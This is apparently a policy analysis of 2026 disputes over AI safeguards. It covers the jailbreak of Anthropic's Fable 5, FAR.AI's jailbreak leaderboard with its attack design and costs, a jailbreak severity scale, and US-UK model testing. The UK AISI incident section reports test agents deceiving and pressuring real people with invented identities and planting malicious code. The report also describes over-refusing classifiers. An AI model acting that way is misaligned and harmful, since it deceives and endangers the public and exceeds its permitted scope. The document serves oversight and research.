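David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave the fullest account under his own name in a post on June 13. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reproduces his argument. Sacks said a trusted partner had found a jailbreak of the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. He said the administration asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and acted "reluctantly" after Amodei declined. Sacks thought a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon was serious almost by definition.

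He presented all this as what he believed after conversations with people inside and outside the government, so even this on-the-record account is secondhand. Most of the other claims come from unnamed sources. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes a senior official. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* relates that a White House official told Politico the controls were a last resort after hours of begging. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports an official's complaint that Anthropic knew a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway.

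| Claim | Who makes it | What contradicts or complicates it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic declined to fix the flaw or withdraw the model | Sacks, secondhand, and unnamed officials | Sources close to Anthropic deny that it refused to fix anything |
| Officials demanded withdrawal within 90 minutes and gave no details | Unnamed Anthropic sources | An unnamed official says talks had gone on for hours that morning |
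| The government explicitly approved the launch | Anthropic | A source close to the company says only that officials did not object |
| The bypass opened up Mythos's full hacking abilities | Fox Business, reporting officials' concerns | Moussouris's reading and Anthropic's tests |
| A China-linked group had gained access to Mythos | An unnamed source, who called it a suspicion | Anthropic says officials did not raise it when they discussed the jailbreak |

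The documents show that the government's letter gave no specific reasons and that Anthropic publicly disputed the need for a recall. They do not show whether Anthropic offered a repair on June 12. Both accounts of the phone calls could be roughly true. If Anthropic thought nothing needed fixing, it could honestly deny having refused a fix, while the officials on the calls could have understood its position as a refusal.

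Officials also complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the executive order. But the order's framework was voluntary, and the agencies had until August to write it.

The Washington Post, as Herrera and Nolan summarise it, reported a different source of alarm, which was Anthropic's distribution of Mythos. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive the model, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The NSA was urging emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. If this is right, it would explain why the order covered Mythos 5, whose users didn't need Amazon's trick, and why it barred foreigners, although Americans could also type "fix this code". An export ban is poorly suited to fixing a safeguard that can be bypassed, but it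 is a more natural response to concern about who has the unguarded model.

### How access returned

Anthropic had engineers in Washington by June 14. The company hoped to prove that it had already solved the problem, the unnamed official told Axios, but CAISI and the NSA found its changes insufficient and asked for more. On June 26 the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned to users around the world the next day.

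The main repair was a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Moussouris was therefore half right, since Anthropic could suppress the behaviour, but doing so made the model less useful to defenders.

The classifier may not hinder attackers much. When it blocks a request, Anthropic passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that, in Anthropic's own comparison, found the same flaws. Unless Opus 4.8's safeguards stop the request, the user may get much the same help.

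According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement in return for three promises from Anthropic: to find and deal with security risks, to tell the government about malicious use, and to help write standards for later models. Anthropic's published commitments are more specific. For models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it will give government partners early access to both the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic staff on hand. It will also tell officials about significant jailbreaks and let them test the fixes. These commitments go beyond the executive order because they cover safeguards, but they don't set a standard the safeguards must meet.

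None of the published conditions concerns nationality. The government had barred foreigners from Fable 5 and then let it return worldwide, which supports the view that officials used export law because it was the most readily available tool.

Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) quotes Lutnick's announcement that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. That is close to a sufficiency verdict, which neither CAISI nor UK AISI had been willing to give in 2025. But Lutnick did not explain what the model had to achieve. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". CAISI may have thought the old ones were strong overall but had one weakness, which would fit the official's account. If it had no such reservation, it is hard to see why the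 model needed to be offline for 18 days.

### Guardrails that nobody can bypass

According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials insisted during the talks on guardrails for Fable 5 that people could not bypass. No named official has set out such a standard, and the government eventually accepted something weaker.

No developer has met this standard. UK AISI had found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, and Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, pointed out on the first night that no AI model had ever avoided being jailbroken. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. FAR.AI later tested Fable 5 along with other companies' models. OpenAI's red team found new jailbreaks for GPT-6 Astra.

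In cybersecurity the standard is also hard to define, because an attacker and a defender can send exactly the same words. Suppose a million people ask a model to fix some code, and 100 of them are attackers. A filter that catches 99% of the attackers and wrongly stops 2% of everyone else will block 99 attackers and about 20,000 honest programmers. Catching the last attacker for certain would mean refusing everybody. (The numbers are invented, and generous to the filter, which has to guess people's intentions from their code.)

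Anthropic argued that applying this standard to everyone would essentially halt all new releases. The government applied it only to Anthropic, and GPT-5.5 stayed available even though Anthropic says that model could find the same flaws. An administration official told Axios that other models were not a threat to national security because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set, and that any future model at that level would have to go through the administration. This principle is more sensible than requiring perfect resistance, but someone has to decide how strong a Mythos-class model's safeguards must be, and officials never published an answer.

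### The case for acting

The government's decision can be defended without requiring safeguards to be perfect. Anthropic itself had warned in April that releasing Mythos could have severe consequences for economies, public safety and national security. If so, only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using Mythos's abilities. Within two days of the launch, outsiders had got past some of those safeguards by rewording a request. Officials could not determine in an afternoon how much this technique could bypass, and the people assuring them that it was harmless had a flagship product to protect. Anthropic had also asked for this kind of oversight. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that two days before the ban, Amodei had called for mandatory testing by a qualified third party. The company also says governments should be able to block unsafe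 releases through a fair and transparent legal process.

A temporary withdrawal can make sense even if the flaw is probably trivial. Let p be the chance that leaving the model online while the tests run leads to a catastrophe that withdrawal would have prevented, L the loss from that catastrophe, and C the cost of withdrawing. Withdrawal is worth it when

p × L > C

If the loss is $100 billion and the cost is $1 billion, taking the model offline is worthwhile when p exceeds 1%. A careful official could therefore think it 95% likely that Amazon had found nothing important and still want the model offline until someone had checked.

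But p includes only harm that the withdrawal would have prevented. If attackers could get the same help from GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.7, withdrawing Fable 5 prevented very little. C also includes the flaws that defenders failed to find in the meantime, and the ban on Mythos 5 made that part of C larger. So the argument depends on whether the bypass gave access to abilities that other models lacked. The unnamed official told Axios that the government had run its own tests but did not describe the results. On the public evidence, there was a good case for pausing Fable 5 for a few days and a much weaker one for eighteen, and the flaw in Fable 5 gave no reason to withdraw Mythos 5.

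As a judge of the safeguards, the government had access that few outsiders could match, and it did not depend on Anthropic for money. But earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company insisted on contract terms against the use of its models for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and Anthropic was challenging the label in court. That dispute could have biased the government against Anthropic, and its rejection is informative only if it would have approved good safeguards. Sacks denied any connection between the two disputes. Officials were not restricting Anthropic alone, which supports his denial. In late June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers at the government's request.

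### A scale for jailbreaks

Both sides had argued about severity without an agreed way to measure it. Software engineers have one for ordinary flaws, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, on which it was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor adds up scores for four things:

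- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to get from the trick to a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could come across the trick.

A jailbreak with zero capability gain gets CJS-0 without further scoring. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum level. Assessors may raise the level, for example if nobody can fix the vulnerability soon, but they may not lower it.

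Applying the scale to Amazon's finding shows where the two sides disagreed. The trick consists of three ordinary words, so anyone would score it high for discoverability. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything Amazon demonstrated, the capability gain is zero and the other scores do not matter. If the trick gave access to Mythos's full abilities, it would score at or near the top. A shared scale would not have ended the argument on June 12, but both sides would have known which test to run first.

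The draft measures gain against the tools available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw in December 2021 would have been serious, but the same jailbreak scores zero now that every scanner detects it. This approach is reasonable for a single known bug but less reassuring for abilities in general, because each company's release raises the baseline for the next. A jailbreak could fall to CJS-0 while the harm people can do with AI keeps growing.

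The draft also doesn't assign the scoring to anyone independent. Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies listen to outside reports but dispute their severity, which they have an incentive to play down. A developer that scores jailbreaks of its own models would still have that incentive. Anthropic still describes the scale as an early draft. It has opened a public channel for jailbreak reports on HackerOne, a bug bounty platform.

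### Amazon's several interests

Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, which had recently filed to go public. Amazon sells access to Claude through its cloud business, and as one of the first Glasswing partners it used Mythos to look for flaws in its own software. It also develops AI models that compete with Claude.

Amazon stood to lose as an investor, a reseller and a user when the models went offline, so its warning was partly against its own interest, which makes it less likely that the report was made up. But Amazon also stood to gain as a rival, and as a supplier of cloud services to the government it had reason to be seen warning of a risk. Kahn found it unclear why Amazon had decided to test Fable 5's safeguards. An Amazon spokesperson said only that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks and that it does not share the details.

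Amazon's motive hardly matters for the technical finding, because a tester with a conflict of interest can still produce good evidence if others can repeat the test. Anthropic obtained the report, examined the technique and trained a classifier against it. The motive matters more for what Jassy told Bessent about how serious the finding was, which nobody can check by repeating a test. According to the people familiar with Amazon, Jassy stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those of other companies. If so, officials took a general warning and acted on it against a single company. Amazon's role in drafting the severity scale is harder to defend, because it helps Amazon decide how severely its rivals' jailbreaks are rated.

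### Assessors for the government's tests

The agencies finished the framework under Executive Order 14409 at the start of August. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) pointed out that the order makes the tests and the threshold secret but not the framework itself, which observers had expected to read. The administration decided not to publish it, according to Fortune (2026). It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) described the arrangement as de facto licensing and noted that outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

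In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu proposes a way to have the tests checked while keeping them secret. She objects to the NSA director's double role because nobody outside has the standing to catch a mistake. She wants the Defense Department to bring in federally funded research centres as third-party assessors. Centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute already do secret work for the government, have the staff and secure buildings for it, and do not depend on AI companies for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. Liu also wants NIST to publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner, so that organisations could see whether they qualified.

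The proposal would add expertise and a second opinion with only a modest delay. It would increase independence from the companies more than independence from the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the assessors and already has contracts with them, so a centre that contradicted the NSA director would be contradicting an important customer. This conflict of interest is milder than the one that arises when a developer pays its own auditor.

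Liu's assessors would also have done little for Fable 5. They would examine how the government measures hacking ability, but the dispute in June was about whether Fable 5's safeguards held. Nobody disputed that the underlying model was extremely good at hacking. To settle the dispute, the assessors would have needed Amazon's report, the complete model with its safeguards, and permission to publish at least whether "fix this code" worked on flaws that weaker models could not find.

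## FAR.AI's comparison of four companies' safeguards

When Anthropic and the US government argued over Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, no public test had compared its safeguards with those of other companies' models. FAR.AI, a California nonprofit, published such a test on July 29. It attacked models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI (now part of SpaceX) through their paid developer APIs, with only a customer's access. Two of the models withstood every attack, but FAR.AI broke the safeguards on each of the other two for less than $300.

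### The design

Timm and colleagues wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half ask for technical details with little legitimate use, and outside specialists reviewed those requests. The other half openly state a harmful purpose.

The team gathered 67 techniques, mostly adapted from published papers, code repositories and online forums, and combined them into 1,500 candidate jailbreaks. A program assembled 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose the techniques for the other 500.

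Trying every candidate on every request would have cost too much, so FAR.AI used three rounds for each model and domain:

1. It tried the candidate on 8 requests and dropped it if fewer than half succeeded.
2. It tried the survivors on 24 new requests, with the same pass mark.
3. It ran the remaining candidates on all 72 requests and counted a universal jailbreak if at least 75% succeeded.

Automated graders checked that each answer complied with the request, stayed on topic and contained enough of the harmful content that FAR.AI had listed in advance. A cruder test would count too many answers as harmful, because some models now respond to dangerous questions with answers that sound helpful but leave out the dangerous part.

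The models were not tested under quite the same conditions. FAR.AI tested Gemini 3.1 Pro two weeks before the others, with a lower limit on answer length. It also ran the first round on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a lower reasoning setting, which generally makes a model easier to jailbreak. The length limit and the reasoning setting should, if anything, have favoured Gemini, so they do not explain its poor result.

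### What broke, and for how much

| | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | 0 | 0 | 18 | 63 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided candidates | 0 | 0 | 231 | 385 |
| Average cost of finding one by random search | Over $14,000 | Over $14,000 | $278 | $58 |

The expert's results reflect worse on Google's and xAI's safeguards than the prices do. More than three-quarters of the expert's combinations worked on Grok 4.5 in at least one domain, and nearly half worked on Gemini. The older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also withstood every attack, while Grok 4.3 did not, so the difference seems to come from how the companies build safeguards rather than from a single release.

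FAR.AI calculated these average prices by dividing what it spent on queries by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, leaving out the cost of building the toolkit. Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost for an attacker who needs only one jailbreak, screens candidates cheaply and then checks the promising ones on about a hundred requests. Outside biology, that attacker would pay $102 to $206 per domain for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini. The "under $300" figure therefore depends on the method, but the ranking stayed the same under every set of assumptions they tried.

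The exception was biology, for which random search found no universal jailbreak in any of the four models. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), claims that $58 was enough to extract harmful information from Grok in every domain, which goes further than the technical results support.

Google's interface blocked at least 97% of the plain biology requests before the model answered, but less than 3% of those in any other domain. Google evidently knows how to build such a filter. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, said in the Cognitive Revolution podcast interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that developers all started with biology and that good safeguards take about a year of refinement. He suspected that some companies had never made chemical, nuclear or explosive threats their top priority.

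The graders' errors may also make the biology result look better than it should. FAR.AI compared the graders' decisions with human judgments and found that the graders missed about 24% of successful jailbreaks overall and 33% of those in biology. If those misses were spread evenly, a biology jailbreak that worked every time would score about 67%, below the 75% mark. They cannot be spread that evenly, since the graders did find ten universal biology jailbreaks in Grok 4.3, but they still make a zero in the biology column less reassuring.

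Other organisations have since tested newer models. F5, which sells security products, also ranked Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last in *AI Insights August 2026* (2026). Its later *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* rank a version of Grok 4.7 third, so xAI may have improved its safeguards. In November, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reported that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons had a 5.7% chance of success against Google's Gemini 4 Neon and a 1.4% chance against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. These results are not directly comparable with FAR.AI's because the attacks and scoring differ.

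### How strong a model that "held" might be

The formula for a test that finds nothing applies to the number of candidates tried as well as to hours of testing. If none of 1,000 random candidates succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the share that would succeed is ln(20)/1,000, or about 0.3%. Timm and colleagues calculate that their techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. If the sample was representative, as many as 300,000 combinations could therefore still work against a model that resisted all 1,000.

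The $14,000 figure is the same limit in dollars. It is identical for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol because it reflects how far FAR.AI searched, so one model could still be much stronger than the other.

FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which are more powerful but cost more to run. It uses them in some of its pre-release testing and its work for governments. Gleave told Cognitive Revolution that, with enough effort, people can still find a universal jailbreak for all of these models.

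The leaderboard also does not penalise models for refusing too much, so a model that refused everything would tie for first place. Anthropic's interface blocked all 360 requests when FAR.AI sent them without a jailbreak, but it also blocks some harmless ones. When Gleave once asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented, it treated this as a biology question and passed him to a weaker model. In December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that is meant to correct for excessive refusals by also measuring whether models answer harmless requests.

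### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI proposed a Minimal Standard for Safeguards with its results. To meet version 1.0, a company must have reasonable, up-to-date defences, so that no known or easily discovered attack of the listed kinds reliably yields practical help with mass-casualty weapons or hacking. Companies can choose their own defences, but Timm and colleagues recommend monitoring the model's reasoning and internal activity, filtering requests and answers separately, training the model to put its developer's rules above a user's instructions, and testing attacks in combination. They based these recommendations on defences that developers have described and deployed, and on their own red-teaming.

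A company that fails to stop these attacks cannot argue that nobody knows how when two of its competitors do. Judging a company against its competitors also avoids the argument about how much risk is tolerable, because the standard is only what others have already achieved.

A pass is much less informative than a fail. The standard resembles Judge A in the invented example at the start, whose approvals added little information but whose rejections were right about 91% of the time (120 of the 132 rejected safeguards were bad).

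The standard also measures companies against each other rather than against the danger. If every company had poor protection against some new kind of misuse, there would be no better practice to compare them with. A safeguard that is good enough for today's models may also be far too weak for a model that gives an attacker much more help.

FAR.AI argues for a common minimum standard because an attacker who fails with one model can try another. But the first leaderboard omits open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves, because FAR.AI is still working out a fair standard for them. Davies reported far less progress in protecting these models, since attackers can alter them directly and remove the guardrails. In May, FAR.AI tested the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Pro for *Security Stress Test* (2026), and low-skill attacks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain. FAR.AI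 used a jailbroken copy of that model to draft the harmful requests for the leaderboard. Even if Google and xAI met the standard, a determined attacker could still use an open-weight model, though perhaps a less capable one.

### Who decides at Google and xAI

Google leaves the decision to internal committees. Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches a "critical capability level" needs a safety case, and Google may make the model generally available only after an "appropriate corporate governance body" finds that case adequate. The framework gives three examples of bodies that may approve the company's response to such a model: DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. Unlike Anthropic, which has a Responsible Scaling Officer, Google does not name one person who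 must answer for the verdict. A model below the critical level does not need this safety case, so Gemini could fail FAR.AI's test without Google breaking its own rules.

xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 was vaguer about people but more precise about the pass mark. The company planned to appoint "risk owners" for particular dangers, but it did not say who would rule on a release. It did say that a model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries.

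A numerical threshold is easier to check than a word like "adequate", but this one means little until the company specifies the queries and whether they come with a jailbreak. When FAR.AI sent each of 360 requests ten times without a jailbreak, Grok 4.5 gave at least one harmful answer to 15 of them, or about 4%, which would pass. With a universal jailbreak, it complied with at least 75% of the requests in a domain.

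Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, responded that nobody should take the results as a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's security, because jailbreaks vary in severity. He added that Google tests extensively for severe misuse and uses several layers of protection. xAI did not respond to a request for comment.

Shah's point about severity is fair, because FAR.AI checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct or would help someone build a weapon. Research is divided on whether jailbreaks make a model's answers worse. Gleave cited one experiment in which accuracy fell by up to 92% and more recent work by Anthropic that found almost no loss in newer models. Google could settle the question for Gemini by comparing jailbroken answers with those of an unprotected version, which FAR.AI does not have. Until it does, 231 universal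 jailbreaks are a good reason to doubt the safeguards outside biology.

The companies disagree on what counts as severe. Gleave told Cognitive Revolution that one developer had dismissed a universal jailbreak as "not on our roadmap", while another treated the same kind of output as a top priority.

### What a customer can and cannot see

Any customer can run a test like this, so a company with weak safeguards cannot avoid it by declining to cooperate. A customer also tests the product as sold, including whatever filters are running. FAR.AI could use the same attacks on all four companies and publish their names. UK AISI had found a similarly wide gap between companies in 2025 but did not identify them.

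But a customer sees much less than UK AISI's testers, who could read the reasoning of OpenAI's monitor. They broke GPT-5's safeguards, which FAR.AI had not done in its own test.

The leaderboard also gives companies no credit for banning attackers. FAR.AI's more careful estimate multiplies the price of a query by the number of queries an attacker needs, with a correction for near-identical jailbreaks, but it leaves out lost accounts, which the safety case by Clymer and colleagues includes. Gleave thinks bans achieve little now because resellers make new accounts easy to get. He suggests requiring a deposit of, say, $500 before a customer can use the latest model. If the company banned an attacker once and kept the deposit, the $58 jailbreak of Grok would cost $558.

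Another problem is that the tests took place after release, so the public was already using all four models when FAR.AI published its results. FAR.AI gave the companies an unredacted report before publication so that they could fix weaknesses, but it had no say in whether they released the models. It also tested Fable 5 only after the government had intervened and Anthropic had then added a classifier, so the good result cannot show who was right about the original safeguards in June.

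### Who pays FAR.AI

FAR.AI secured more than $30 million in funding commitments in 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the main supporters. Their chief donors are Dustin Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and Jaan Tallinn, all of whom Anthropic named as investors when it announced its 2021 funding round. These ties are a reason to look for bias towards Anthropic, but the results show little sign of it. OpenAI's model did as well as Anthropic's, and F5 agreed about which models belonged at the top and bottom.

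FAR.AI also works with companies it ranks. It offers developers pre-release testing and consulting, according to *FAR.AI is an AI security research and adoption non-profit*, and *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* describes how FAR.AI worked with OpenAI to test GPT-5 and improve its safeguards. This could affect the ranking even without favouritism, because a company that has already fixed the weaknesses FAR.AI found should do better on a test that draws on FAR.AI's experience.

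FAR.AI has rules to limit the conflict. In *We are committed to transparency*, it says it keeps the right to publish findings that do not reveal confidential information, and has turned down contracts that would have restricted this. It may delay publication to prevent harm, for example until a company has fixed a flaw, but not to spare a company commercial embarrassment. It also promises to disclose what share of its revenue comes from consulting for developers. That figure would be most useful next to the ranking, along with the names of the companies that paid.

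## The US asks companies to hold new models back from UK testers

FAR.AI can attack any model it can buy access to, but UK AISI's deeper tests depend on the developer's cooperation. In September 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates American cybersecurity policy, asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until US authorities had tested them. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, Politico first reported the request on September 24, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day.

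### The models and the reason

Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the request covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The companies had launched all three on September 22, two days before the public heard of the request, so by then UK AISI had lost its chance to find weaknesses that the developers could fix before release.

*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.1, released earlier that month, was the first model Anthropic released without including UK AISI in its pre-release tests. Anthropic said in its announcement that only a set of American organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to give domestic and international partners access as quickly as possible. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses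 ban* (Butcher, 2026) blames the White House for the restriction. Politico was more cautious, reporting only that Anthropic appeared to have agreed so far.

A senior administration official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. The official added that the developers were American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". That statement is hard to reconcile with the release of GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI included UK AISI's results in the system card it published at the beginning of September. US agencies may have finished with Astra by then, or the policy may have been newer than the official implied.

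The security argument makes sense for a model that only a small group can use. If a model can find unknown flaws in common software, a government will want to repair its own systems before more people get access to the model. The argument is weaker for Opus 5.5 and the two GPT-6 models, which had already launched. But the request may still have been partly justified, because UK AISI often tests models with their safeguards off, which makes them more dangerous than the public versions.

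Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. The White House did not reply to either outlet. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model.

Neither report mentions a legal order, but both companies had reason to take a request seriously. In June, 13 days after the Commerce Department forced Claude Fable 5 offline, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the same White House office had helped persuade OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6. A company that had watched Anthropic lose its main product for 18 days could see the risk of refusing.

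### How access came back

The US reversed its position in October. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) carried a Reuters summary of the Telegraph's report, dated October 11, that American developers could again give Britain early access without going against the administration. Butcher adds that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied privately and the change also covered Google DeepMind.

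*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. It lasted longer for Anthropic's models, since the press was reporting the absence of Mythos 5.1 by September 9, at least 32 days before the reversal.

Access resumed in practice. In December, UK AISI published tests of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, and it had also tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release. But the institute had learned that it needs permission from both the developer and the US government to get early access to an American model.

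### What the agreements provide

CAISI, the American institute, signed its first testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. It added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that officials had since renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and President Trump's AI action plan.

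According to the short published descriptions of the agreements, CAISI may evaluate models before release, assess them afterwards and do related research. MeriTalk reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, some on models that remained unreleased. CAISI said the agreements encouraged "voluntary product improvements", which suggests that a company can hear about a weakness and decide not to fix it.

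UK AISI's arrangements are also voluntary. It describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "voluntary collaborations". It signed a new research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025, and in May 2026 it announced a partnership with Microsoft that includes testing safeguards.

Neither institute has announced any power to delay a release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the British institute has no legal power even to demand a model. CAISI has more influence because it belongs to the department that imposed the export controls on Fable 5, and its doubts about Anthropic's first repairs helped keep the model offline. But that influence came from export law, not from CAISI's agreement with Anthropic.

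The public descriptions of the agreements do not make clear whether the institutes need a developer's consent to publish. Both institutes have published evaluations of Chinese models, including some that anyone can download, for which they need no permission. For American models, the best evidence is what UK AISI has published. On September 28, while the White House request was still in force, it reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI still gave UK AISI access to GPT-6.2 Astra before release. So UK AISI can, at least sometimes, publish unwelcome findings about a model's behaviour and keep its access. It has not published the number of open jailbreaks in a named product on the day the product goes on sale, which a company would probably dislike much more.

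An institute can also be too close to its own government. Axios notes that CAISI's director, Chris Fall, took over after Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, was reportedly pushed out four days into the job. An agreement also doesn't protect a company from other parts of the government. An analyst quoted by CIO Dive said the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a security risk even though the company was working with CAISI. He still called the new agreements "political insurance" for businesses that buy AI. If customers see them that way, developers are under commercial pressure to sign, even though the agreements are legally voluntary.

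### When the tester lost control of a test

From July 25 to 28, AI agents in one of UK AISI's cyber tests acted against real people and organisations. UK AISI published an account of the incident on August 4.

The test used two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. AISI ran seven models through them and counted 19 actions that went beyond the exercise. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

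In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. It also sent files to real people to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. Another agent posted public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same task, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

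The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no evidence of real harm. It acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were alert.

UK AISI acknowledged its own part in the incident. In some runs, staff had set up the task wrongly, so going outside the exercise looked to the agent like the only way to succeed. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. The institute had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. No system monitored the test as it ran. Staff noticed the behaviour only three days after it began, when general security monitoring picked up data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from.

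An old assumption about risk, an unchanged setting and a monitor pointed at the wrong place are the kinds of mistake an outside tester is supposed to catch in a company. They do not make the institute's findings about other people's safeguards wrong, but an institute that asks for models with the protections removed has to be able to contain them, and in July it could not fully do so. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (2026) quotes Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, as saying that detecting such incidents afterwards "will not be enough".

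UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests while it tightened internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs evaluations. On October 1, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its work. The pause overlapped with the White House request, so even if Anthropic had handed over Mythos 5.1 in early September, the institute would probably have had to postpone the most dangerous tests of the model's hacking abilities.

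The institute also handled the aftermath better than many companies might have. It reported its own errors a week after finding the problem, told GitHub, where the agents had acted, and said it would work with METR on an independent review. On October 23 it published a further investigation of why Mythos 5 behaved as it did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) came out the same day. The officials Politico quoted about the September request did not cite the incident, although it would have been a better argument than the companies' nationality.

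### Britain's plans for a legal power

In mid-October the British government proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes the clause as a very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and require them to test their models, with sanctions for those that refuse. An AI developer could fall under the bill as a critical supplier if, say, an energy company used its model.

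Smith opposes the clause and objects that ministers introduced it so late that Parliament would have about one day to examine it. She says the powers would go to the government, which is not quite the same as putting UK AISI on a legal footing. AISI did not ask for that role, and wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on October 12, 2026, that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers".

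MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wanted to go further. In November their *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of statutory powers to obtain models, to have safety claims independently verified, and to restrict or halt a deployment. The committee noted that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither early access nor any action when the public assessment of a model's safety differs from the company's. It wanted ministers, who answer to Parliament, to decide what risk is acceptable. UK AISI would then supply evidence for their decision.

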